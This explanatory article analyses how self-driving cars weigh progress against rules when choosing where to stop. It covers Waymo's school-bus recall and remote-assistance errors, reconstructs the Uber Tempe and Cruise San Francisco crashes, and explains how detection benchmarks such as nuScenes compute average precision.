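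The three commands are a reasonable simplification for models that plan the next five seconds. A car travelling at 30 mph covers about 67 metres in that time, and it doesn't need an address to plan that far. But none of the commands means "stop here", so a model can't learn from them where a trip ends. They also settle some decisions in advance. If the recording car turned left because the road ahead had flooded, the command is "go left", and the model doesn't have to work out that the original route is unusable. Waymo cautions on its dataset page that the data do not reflect the full capabilities of its systems, and its commercial cars do stop at addresses.

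### Where the cars stop

Parking tickets give a rough picture of where those stops go wrong. Waymo's cars received 589 tickets in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in 2026 by July 19, according to city data in Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The weekly average rose from about 80 in 2025 to about 145 in 2026. Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) puts the fines since the start of 2025 at $957,008, or about $115 a ticket.

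The fleet grew quickly over the same period, so the figures don't show that each car parks worse than it used to. They also leave out illegal stops where the car left before an officer found it. They are mainly useful as evidence of which aim the cars put second. According to The Washington Times (2025), Waymo said that most of its violations happened after drop-offs, and that a car typically stops in a restricted zone when the only alternatives are a busy road or a place far from the rider's destination.

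For the man with the walking frame, a restricted space by the door could well be better than a legal one 300 metres away, and many taxi drivers would make the same choice. But stopping there can inconvenience other people. San Francisco's transit agency recorded more than two hours of lost service in 2024 because of Waymo cars that had parked illegally or collided with transit vehicles. *Waymo's Robotaxis Have A Parking Problem* (Dnistran, 2026) reports that Waymo's largest parking fine in Austin, $519, was for a car in a space reserved for disabled people. Most of Waymo's fines there were for stopping in tow-away zones.

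A destination can also become a bad one while the car is on its way there. At about 2 am one night in March 2026, a Waymo car was going to pick up a rider in central Austin, close to the scene of a mass shooting. The Daily Dot's *Next level dystopian* describes how it stopped across the street, blocking an ambulance. A police officer spoke to the company through the car's speakers and then, according to CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*, got in and drove it away. Waymo said the car had begun a U-turn to clear the road. The head of the county's ambulance service said crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds and that he did not believe the blockage affected any patient.

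In a letter to developers on July 8, NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars entering emergency scenes, blocking ambulances, or failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and cones. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, called this a functional insufficiency, meaning a hazard that arises because the design can't cope with the situation, even though nothing has broken. The letter went to the whole industry, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) took Waymo to be its target. Texas has also adopted rules requiring robotaxi companies to have emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

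### Costs, constraints and ranked rules

In all of these cases the planner must weigh progress towards the destination against something else. Developers can set this up with weighted costs, fixed constraints or ranked rules, and the choice matters most when the car has been waiting a long time.

The following example is invented and is not any company's code. A car has stopped for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The planner can keep waiting or drive past. Waiting costs 0.5 points for each second the car has been stationary, a term developers might include so that the car won't sit behind a broken-down lorry all day. Passing costs 20 points for breaking the rule about buses, plus 1,000 points multiplied by the probability of a collision, which the software puts at 0.001. The car passes when waiting becomes the more expensive option:

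0.5 × T > 20 + 1,000 × 0.001

where T is the number of seconds it has been stationary. The right-hand side is 21, so the car waits for 42 seconds and then drives past the bus, although nothing about the bus or the children has changed.

| Time stationary | Cost of waiting | Cost of passing | Weighted costs | Fixed constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 5 | 21 | Wait | Wait |
| 40 seconds | 20 | 21 | Wait | Wait |
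| 45 seconds | 22.5 | 21 | Pass | Wait |
| 5 minutes | 150 | 21 | Pass | Wait |

Raising the penalty for passing from 20 points to 200 extends the wait to 402 seconds, or nearly seven minutes. That would outlast most school bus stops, but perhaps not one where the driver is loading several wheelchairs. Developers could instead cap the penalty for waiting at 15 points, so that waiting alone could never outweigh the 20-point penalty for passing. But if the software also added 10 points for blocking another vehicle, the total for waiting would rise to 25 and the car would pass.

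A fixed constraint instead removes "drive past" from the list of options for as long as the stop arm is out, and the planner compares penalties only among the options that remain. The car would wait even if the penalty for waiting reached a million points. Most people would want this around children, but if the software mistakes a sticker on a parked bus for a stop arm, the car will wait until somebody intervenes. The constraint also does nothing if the software fails to detect a real arm. When several constraints together rule out every option, the planner needs a fallback instruction.

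With ranked rules, the planner compares its options on the most important rule first and uses lower rules only to break ties. Suppose the order is to avoid endangering people, then to stay stopped for school buses, then to avoid blocking buses and emergency vehicles, and last to make progress. If waiting and passing are equally safe, the car waits however long it takes, because staying stopped for school buses ranks above the remaining rules. If developers put avoiding blockages above staying stopped, the car will leave as soon as its software classifies it as being in the way. Unlike a fixed constraint, a ranked rule can be overridden by a more important one, so the car could move if a lorry were about to hit it from behind.

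Two options are almost never exactly equally safe, so if ranked rules were applied strictly, the rule about endangering people would decide everything. The car might never leave the kerb, because staying parked is nearly always a little safer. Developers therefore have to treat small differences in risk as ties and decide how small those differences must be.

Researchers make the same kind of choice when they score driving models. Xu and colleagues criticise one widely used score, PDMS, for giving heavy priority to progress, comfort and the time left before a collision. They argue that comfort should come second when a car has to dodge something like a falling scooter. PDMS also penalises leaving the road, even though a car may reasonably put two wheels on the verge to avoid a crash. For their own score, Xu and colleagues have experts rate three possible paths from 0 to 10. The experts can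 take all of this into account, but how they rank the aims stays implicit in their ratings.

### What a stopped school bus means

Perception software can represent a stopped school bus as a large yellow box, which is enough to keep the car from hitting it but not enough to obey the law. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and remain stopped. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, sent to Waymo in December 2025, classifies the signs and signals on a bus as traffic control devices, the legal category that includes traffic lights. A bus with its stop arm out is therefore both a vehicle and a red light, and it can require traffic to stop in the opposite lanes as well as behind it.

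The signals also mean that children hidden by the bus may be about to step out from in front of it, so an empty lane beside the bus may not stay empty. A city bus at an ordinary stop can look much the same to a detector, but drivers are often allowed to pass it. A car that labels both only as "bus" would miss the distinction that matters most here. The car would also need to track the signals, because the duty to wait ends when the bus driver switches them off, not when the last visible child reaches the pavement.

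### How "don't block the bus" beat "stay stopped"

On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car approached a stopped school bus in Atlanta from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and went past the extended stop arm on the other side. The agency opened an investigation in October and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

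Waymo explained the cause on December 10, when it recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. Its filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), describes features that keep the cars from impeding "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. When a car had stopped for a school bus, the software could classify it as impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way. After the update, the software no longer ranked getting out of the way above staying stopped while the bus had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

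The features were not new, but Waymo said the problem appeared only with a software release dated August 20, 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software began to wrongly classify cars as being in the bus's way. The order of priorities may therefore have been wrong for some time without doing much harm, because the software seldom applied it around a stopped school bus. Testing only the accuracy of the new method's predictions could easily miss this, because the effect of an error depends on what the planner does next.

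"Don't block priority vehicles" is a reasonable rule. The car in front of the Austin ambulance needed to follow it, and Morrison asks developers for more of it in the letter. The mistake was letting it override the duty to stay stopped. Even with an ambulance behind it, a car beside a stopped school bus should look for a way to make room without driving past the children.

Waymo also said in the filing that no collisions had occurred, and that the sensors and software for detecting and avoiding people still worked fully while its cars drove past the buses. If so, the cars could still recognise pedestrians and would probably have braked for a child in plain view. This is a safeguard, but it doesn't replace stopping for the bus. At 10 mph, a car that brakes firmly after a half-second delay needs about 3.7 metres to stop, so it could not stop in time for a child who stepped out from in front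 of the bus 2 metres ahead of the car, however well its detector worked.

### Violations after the update

Waymo finished installing the update on November 17, 2025. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the update had made the cars better than human drivers in this respect, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Waymo wrote in its filing that it had looked at how often people pass school buses illegally, but it gave no rates for people or for its own cars.

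The Austin school district documented 19 cases that autumn of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, including one in which a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked the company on NHTSA's behalf whether it would comply. Waymo declined the district's request, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

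*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that the district had counted 23 violations by late January 2026, and that a spokesperson said they had continued after the recall. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. Any that happened before the August release must have had another cause. Waymo's own account suggests this too, since its engineers found the defect while studying an *increase* in such events.

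Peña said Waymo's cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week. The 12 citations that Waymo linked to the defect came within about seven weeks, so if "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than one encounter in 1,000 led to a citation. The violation rate was probably higher, because a citation requires a camera or a witness and someone to issue it.

### When the car asked a person

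One violation after the update had a different cause. At about 7:55 am on January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car came towards a school bus that was picking up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) uses video to reconstruct what happened next. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent its remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and another car went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the arms still out. The car behind it followed.

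Five human drivers broke the same law at the same stop, which lends some support to Peña's comparison. But the software was handling the car correctly until a human agent wrongly answered "No" about whether the signals were on. If the software accepted that answer as final, neither correcting the order of its priorities nor adding a fixed constraint would have helped. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary account doesn't explain why the agent answered "No".

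One remedy would be to let remote staff keep a car waiting at any time, but release it only if the car's own software also detected no flashing lights or stop arm. This would leave more cars stuck behind buses with faulty signals, and someone would then have to deal with them in person.

NHTSA had asked Waymo about this weak point almost six weeks before the incident. Its December questions covered what remote assistance does around stopped school buses and what criteria the car or the staff use to decide that the car may go. In March, US senator Markey (2026) urged the agency to investigate remote assistance across the industry, after his own inquiry found that companies' standards and qualifications for these workers varied widely.

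### Did the fix work?

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to check whether their recall had solved the problem. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) quotes the agency's finding that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date Waymo said it had finished the update. The Straits Times reported that Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

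NHTSA's finding is worrying, but it doesn't show that the update made no difference. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while the period afterwards could be much longer. If there had been 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the next ten, for example, most would have come after the fix, even though the monthly number had fallen from 10 to 3. Calculating the real rate would require both the number of incidents and the number of buses the cars encountered. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

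The update could also have worked as Waymo described without stopping the violations. It changed what the software does when it classifies the car as blocking a priority vehicle. The January 12 incident happened for another reason, and others may have too. NHTSA is therefore examining whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo's record of no citations since March is encouraging if it holds, but violations can go uncited, and schools were closed for part of that time.

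### The destination of last resort

Sometimes a car should give up on the passenger's destination, for example when a sensor fails or smoke fills the street. It then tries to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state for when it cannot or should not continue the trip. In effect, this is a fallback destination that the software has to choose for itself. Waymo describes its system as Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, and NTSB notes that a system at this level has to manage failures and stop safely without a driver taking over.

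"Stop safely" can mean braking in the lane, pulling over to the kerb or driving to a car park. A worse failure leaves the car with fewer good places it can reach. Braking in the lane requires little more than working brakes. Pulling over also requires the car to detect whatever is beside it, and driving to a car park requires nearly everything an ordinary trip does.

Driving on is sometimes safer than stopping at once, even for the people in the car. Suppose a car on a freeway loses a sensor a minute's drive from an exit, and a recovery crew would need 20 minutes to reach it. If the car stops in its lane, it will be in the path of fast traffic for those 20 minutes. Driving on to a safe place beyond the exit is less risky overall unless a minute of impaired driving is more than 20 times as dangerous as a minute of standing in the lane.

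A stopped car can also put other people at risk, as the one in front of the Austin ambulance might have done. The problem gets worse when many cars stop for the same reason. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled at dark traffic lights and blocked streets that emergency crews needed, according to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*. Stopping may have been the cautious response for each car, but a planner that considers only its own car's risk will not account for twenty others stopping on nearby streets.

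After a collision, the best place to stop depends on where the injured person is. The Waymo car that hit the girl in Santa Monica stopped in its lane almost immediately, and she walked to the kerb. A remote worker, who had also called 911, later directed the car to the side of the road, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Clearing the lane sooner would have helped other traffic, but a car should not move until it has confirmed that nobody is underneath it. A Cruise car failed to do this before it pulled over in San Francisco in 2023.

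## Two crashes in which the categories failed

In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and in San Francisco in 2023, a self-driving car hit a woman its sensors had already detected. Few other crashes have such a detailed public record. Investigators and engineers have reconstructed both to within a fraction of a second, showing which label the software gave each woman, how long it kept that label and what the car did as a result.

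### Tempe: 5.6 seconds of changing labels

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV with an experimental ADS was driving north on Mill Avenue at about 45 mph, the speed limit. It belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, at a place with no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

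The table uses the car's own data, as published in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The investigators give the distances at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds, and the rest are estimated from the speeds the car recorded.

| Seconds before impact | Distance | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 107 m | Vehicle | None |
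| 5.2 | 99 m | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | 80 m | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 74 m | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 to 52 m | Vehicle and other, alternating | Static and along the left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | 50 m | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 48 m | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 28 m | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 22 m | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

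The car had plenty of room to stop at first. Stopping from 45 mph takes about 29 metres at 7 metres per second squared, the hardest braking Uber's software could command. But Uber also limited jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, to 5 metres per second cubed, so the car would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. It would have travelled about 26 metres in that time and another 16 before stopping, for a total of 42 metres.

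The car could therefore have started braking as late as 2.2 seconds before impact and still stopped in time. But in the 3.4 seconds before that point, the software never predicted that the woman would be in the car's path.

### How a new label erased her movement

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its category. When the category changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. After each change it had only one position, which was not enough to calculate a velocity, so it predicted that the woman would stay where she was. Her label switched between "vehicle" and "other" several times in just over a second.

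When a label lasted long enough for the software to predict the woman's movement, the software predicted the wrong direction. It generally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of traveling along that lane, but she was walking across it.

The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other". It treated them as static, and as possible obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path. An unknown object could therefore move steadily towards the car's lane without affecting the car's plans until it got there.

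A much simpler forecast, which assumed the woman would keep moving at a constant velocity, would have predicted that she would be in front of the car while it could still stop. She had just entered the left lane 3.9 seconds before impact, and she was partly in the car's path at 1.5 seconds. The lane was 4.1 metres wide, so she was walking at roughly 1.7 metres per second. The sensors had supplied the positions for this calculation, but anchoring failed because the software kept treating the same woman as a new object.

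### What the crosswalk rule did

Some press coverage of the crash said, understandably but wrongly, that Uber's software could recognise pedestrians only near crosswalks. In one sentence, the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* appears to say that the software failed to classify her as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk.

The software could detect and identify pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it did not give them an explicit goal there, such as reaching the other side. If it kept classifying someone as a pedestrian, it could still predict from their observed velocity that they would cross.

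The NTSB does not explain why the classifier never output "pedestrian" for this woman. The bicycle may have contributed, since it made up much of her outline from the side.

Uber had good reason to expect people to cross away from crosswalks. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing midblock. Their training included such encounters. Beside the crash site, a brick feature on the median looked like a footpath, although signs prohibited crossing there.

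### A second without braking

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software predicted for the first time that the woman was fully in the car's path. By then, stopping in time would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. The software followed Uber's procedure for such emergencies, called action suppression, and held back any braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and calculated another path.

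Uber had added this one-second delay to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. It expected the operator to deal with real emergencies, but the car did not alert her when the delay began, and it travelled almost 19 metres before the delay ended.

The car would then brake as hard as necessary if braking within the permitted limits could still prevent the collision. If not, it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

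If the car had started braking at 1.2 seconds, without the delay, but kept to its jerk limit, it would have hit the woman at about 35 mph instead of 39. Uber later raised that limit to 20 metres per second cubed. With the higher limit and no delay, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph, with about a third of the energy it had at 39 mph.

The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber had set it to switch off whenever the ADS was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands.

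Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's walk, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. It would have started braking only 1.4 seconds before the original impact, but the slower approach gave her time to get out of the way. The British organisation Thatcham Research ran physical tests using a dummy with a bicycle, and these also ended in either no impact or a much slower one. An ordinary Volvo would probably have done better than the experimental system that replaced its safety features.

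The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre might be reasonable in a developmental system, where false alarms are common. It objected to combining that delay with a design that did not brake hard once a collision had become unavoidable. Uber had removed several safeguards that could have caught the software's mistakes, which left the operator as the main safeguard.

### The operator and the probable cause

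The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Her account was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards the phone for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact and looked up 1 second before it. The investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

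They also found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing safety risks poorly and supervising its operators weakly, both because of an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the decision of the woman, whose blood contained methamphetamine, to cross there while impaired.

It makes sense to give the operator a central place in the explanation, because Uber was relying on her to catch the software's errors, but Uber had also made her less likely to catch them. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each test car from two to one. It rarely checked the videos from inside its cars, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. The NTSB also cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automated systems, particularly ones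 that seldom fail.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its software kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross midblock. It no longer delayed emergency braking, and Volvo's system stayed on. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, software from September 2018 classified the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact.

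Uber reported that removing the delay had not increased false alarms. But it had also cut its top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph and was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so this is weak evidence about how often the car would brake unnecessarily on faster roads.

### San Francisco: tracked for 36 seconds, then lost

By 2023, General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, was running driverless cars in San Francisco. On October 2 of that year, one of them hit a woman and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the causes, and the analysis was published with parts blacked out. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the separate timelines in Exponent's analysis into one that measures time from when the Cruise car hit the woman.

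At 9:29 pm the car was empty and waiting at a red light, with a Nissan in the lane to its left. Thirty-eight seconds before impact, its software had started tracking the woman, who was near the far side of the intersection. The light turned green 10 seconds before impact. About two seconds later, she stepped into the far crosswalk from the cars' right, against the signal.

The software predicted that the pedestrian would clear the Cruise car's lane in time, and she did. In the 2.6 seconds she took to cross it, the Cruise car accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph. She then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver did not brake and hit her at 21.7 mph, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. The driver then fled.

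Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, the Cruise software's predicted paths for the two were already consistent with a collision. Exponent found that the software did not account for that possibility. A planner that checks each predicted path only against its own car's path can miss a collision between two other road users. In this case, the collision put the woman back in the Cruise car's lane.

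The software correctly tracked the woman as the same person for 36 seconds, then dropped the track about a second after the Nissan hit her. After that it classified her as a pedestrian intermittently, for the last time 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car reached her.

### Braking for occupied space

The woman entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, about 6.6 metres ahead of it. At the car's speed of 18.4 mph, braking at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in 4.8 metres, leaving 1.7 metres, or about 0.2 seconds, to spare. Exponent similarly found that the car could have avoided her completely if it had braked immediately.

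The car's collision checker first predicted an imminent impact 0.41 seconds before it happened, and the software sent braking and steering commands 0.16 seconds later. The brakes had hardly taken effect when the car hit her at 18.6 mph.

At that point the software had no reliable "pedestrian" label for her. It braked because it detected occupied space ahead, and Cruise had programmed it to assume that whatever occupied the space might be a person. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, counts this among the things that went right. This default was much safer than the one in Tempe, where "other" meant a static object that the car could usually ignore.

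In a blog post attached to *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause* (Kong, 2023), Cruise said the car responded in 460 milliseconds, which it described as faster than most human drivers. That may be true, but the car had less time to respond because it had been speeding up. Koopman points to a California rule that requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action needed to protect the pedestrian.

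If the car had held its speed at 13.5 mph after the woman left its lane, it would have been about 6 metres further back, nearly 13 metres from her, when the first collision threw her back into the lane. Even with the same 0.78-second delay before hard braking, it would have stopped in about 7 metres. The car correctly predicted that she would clear the lane, but it sped up on that basis, which left it less room to stop if something unexpected happened.

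### How the car came to drive on

The car's left front wheel ran over the woman, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after first hitting her. It started moving again within about a twentieth of a second, before receiving a response to its request for remote assistance.

The car moved off because its collision detection software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Just before the collision, the car's own body hid most of the woman from the lidar sensors. According to Exponent's analysis, quoted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian Was* (2024), only her raised leg was in view, bent towards the neighbouring lane, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

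Cruise had programmed its cars to reach a minimal risk condition after a side impact by pulling over. Koopman suggests this may have been a response to public complaints about Cruise cars blocking traffic. A location error also kept the car from detecting that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

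The car reached 7.7 mph with the woman underneath it. A camera on its left side had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. Koopman thinks its training data probably did not include images of legs sticking out from under a car.

The car finally stopped because it detected a wheel spinning abnormally and treated this as a fault. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres). Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected within 5 seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. If it had stayed still for those few seconds, they might have told it not to move.

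### Whether Cruise could have foreseen it

Cruise called the crash an "exceedingly rare event" in its blog post. The company had never encountered this combination of circumstances in millions of miles of driving and simulation, and the standard regulatory and industry tests did not include it. Koopman reports that Cruise employees called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical" when they first analysed it.

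Koopman disagrees, because drivers do hit pedestrians and throw them into other lanes. The woman could also have come back into the Cruise car's path on her own, for example by running back to the kerb she had started from if she had seen the Nissan coming. The car only needed to treat someone stranded between moving vehicles as a reason to slow down, even if it could not predict exactly how she would re-enter its lane. Even Exponent listed the car's failure to anticipate that she might re-enter its lane as a contributing factor.

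Designers of a large fleet also shouldn't leave out a scenario just because it is rare. Cruise had driven about 5 million miles by then. An event that happens once every 5 million miles would happen, on average, about 54 times in the 271 million miles that Waymo's fleet has driven.

Cruise had much less excuse for the dragging than for the first collision. The software had already assumed that it was braking for a person, and Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Cruise could have made its cars stay put after hitting somebody without foreseeing the Nissan's part in the crash, since a cyclist who fell in front of the car could have ended up in the same place.

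Cruise's handling of the aftermath made the crash harder to assess. The next day, a company representative told Kong, a senior analyst at California's Public Utilities Commission, that the car had stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance. The representative did not mention that the car had gone on to pull over or that the woman had been underneath it. A law firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the commission, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials that day. Cruise says it tried to show regulators the full video, but connection problems probably kept some of them from seeing it clearly, and its staff did not point out the dragging.

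California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Koopman cautions that the law firm's report and Exponent's analysis may present Cruise as favourably as possible, since the company commissioned both while trying to regain regulators' trust. That makes the admissions in them easier to believe than the excuses.

### Four questions, two crashes

The four questions about labels from earlier help separate the failures.

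| Question | Tempe | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Did the label apply to the right thing? | No. The software never labelled her a pedestrian. | Yes, until the Nissan hit her. It never classified her legs under the car. |
| Did it stay with the same person? | No. Each new label cut her off from her earlier positions. | Yes, for 36 seconds. The software lost her about a second after the Nissan hit her. |
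| Did it support the right expectations? | No. The software expected her to stay still or travel along the lane. | Partly. It predicted that she would clear the lane, but not that she might come back. |
| Did it lead to the right action? | No. The car delayed braking, then planned only a gradual slowdown. | Partly. The car braked for a possible person, but late, and then drove on. |

A more stable label would not have been enough in Tempe. If the software had called the woman a bicycle from the start, it could still have predicted that she would travel along the left lane. Keeping her earlier positions would have helped it detect that she was moving sideways, but it might still have given more weight to the goal than to those positions. Before running its simulation, Uber changed how its software used past positions, goals and emergency braking, so the result cannot show which of these changes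 would have saved her.

In San Francisco, the car would not have dragged the pedestrian if it had stayed still after the collision, even with all the software's other mistakes. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change this behaviour and, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), said that a car with the new software would have remained stationary. This is a good remedy because it also protects someone under the car whom the sensors can't detect. But the recall changed only what the cars did after a collision, so it did not address the software's failure to account for what the Nissan might do or its decision to speed up near a pedestrian. Cruise had stopped operating by the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025.

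Neither crash happened mainly because the car failed to sense the woman. In Tempe the system reported no sensor faults. Camera footage shows her only about two seconds before impact, but radar and lidar, which do not depend on street lighting, had detected her well before that. A longer-range lidar would have given the software more time, but under the same rules the software might have kept changing her label during that time.

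At the moment of impact, the San Francisco car's own body hid most of the pedestrian from its lidar. Exponent found no hardware or software fault, which makes the crash an example of functional insufficiency. A sensor under the car might have detected her. But the software had tracked her for 36 seconds and then braked for a possible person, which was enough reason to keep the car still until someone had checked.

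## What detection scores show about safety and what they leave out

Researchers compare detectors by running them on recordings that people have labelled. A detector can do well on such a test and still miss a pedestrian the car is about to hit. Suppose someone added the Tempe crash to the nuScenes dataset, whose annotators labelled two frames a second. The 5.6 seconds before impact would add about 11 boxes for the pedestrian to a class that already has 220,194. A detector that missed her in every frame would lose about 0.005 percentage points of recall, the share of real objects it finds.

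A higher detection score is still worth having, because a car can't yield to someone it hasn't detected. But its value as a measure of safety depends on what goes into the average.

### How average precision works

The usual score is average precision, or AP. Precision and recall change with the confidence threshold, so AP combines their values at every threshold into one number. The scoring program sorts the detector's boxes from most to least confident and checks them in that order. A box is correct if it matches a labelled object of the same class that no earlier box has matched, and a false alarm otherwise. In this invented example, a detector outputs five boxes for a street with four pedestrians.

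| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 100% | 25% |
| 0.90 | Yes | 100% | 50% |
| 0.70 | No | 67% | 50% |
| 0.60 | Yes | 75% | 75% |
| 0.30 | No | 60% | 75% |

The detector found the first two people at 100% precision and the third at 75%. It missed the fourth, who counts as zero. AP is the average of these four values, or about 69%. The *nuScenes* version leaves out results with precision or recall below 10%, because they are noisy, and rescales the rest.

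AP depends only on the order of the boxes, so if the detector halved all its confidence scores, its AP would stay the same. But a car with a threshold of 0.5 would then discard all five boxes. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested a detector that missed 3% of pedestrians with no threshold, 23% with a threshold of 0.25 and 57% with a threshold of 0.75. A car has to use its detector at a particular threshold, and AP doesn't show how many people the detector would miss at that threshold.

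The program also needs a rule for when a box matches a person. For pedestrians, Waymo's benchmark requires the predicted and labelled boxes to overlap by at least 50% of their combined volume, according to *Scene Reconstruction as Mapping Priors for 3D Detection* (2026). This is strict for something as narrow as a person, since a box 60 centimetres wide placed 60 centimetres too far left doesn't overlap the labelled box at all. The nuScenes benchmark instead uses the distance between the boxes' centres on the ground. It calculates AP four times, accepting errors of up to 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, and averages the results.

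The supplement to *nuScenes* reports pedestrian scores of 49.9%, 58.9%, 63.3% and 66.8% for PointPillars, an early lidar detector, which average 59.7%. The four scores differ in how far a detected box may be from the pedestrian's true position, with the loosest setting allowing 4 metres. The lane in which the Tempe pedestrian died was 4.1 metres wide, so a box 4 metres off could put a person in the wrong lane, or on the pavement, and still count as correct at that setting.

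Averaging AP over the ten object classes gives mean average precision, or mAP. The main nuScenes score, NDS, combines this with five kinds of error in the boxes that did match:

NDS = [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))] / 10

The errors are in position, size, direction, velocity and attributes such as whether a person is sitting or standing. Any error above 1 counts as 1. Half of the score comes from mAP and half from the quality of the matched boxes.

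Each class has the same weight in mAP, so a ten-point drop on pedestrians lowers mAP no more than a ten-point drop on traffic cones. PointPillars and a camera detector called MonoDIS had almost the same mAP, 30.5% and 30.4%, but PointPillars scored 59.7% on pedestrians and MonoDIS only 37.0%. MonoDIS made up the difference on other classes, including cones.

### What the leading detectors score

The best entry in the 2019 nuScenes detection challenge had an mAP of 52.8%. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 67.3% to 72.1% for four detectors that combine cameras and lidar, without the common practice of pooling several models. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists a top mAP of 77.9% on the nuScenes test set. Fong and colleagues note that progress on the leaderboard has slowed.

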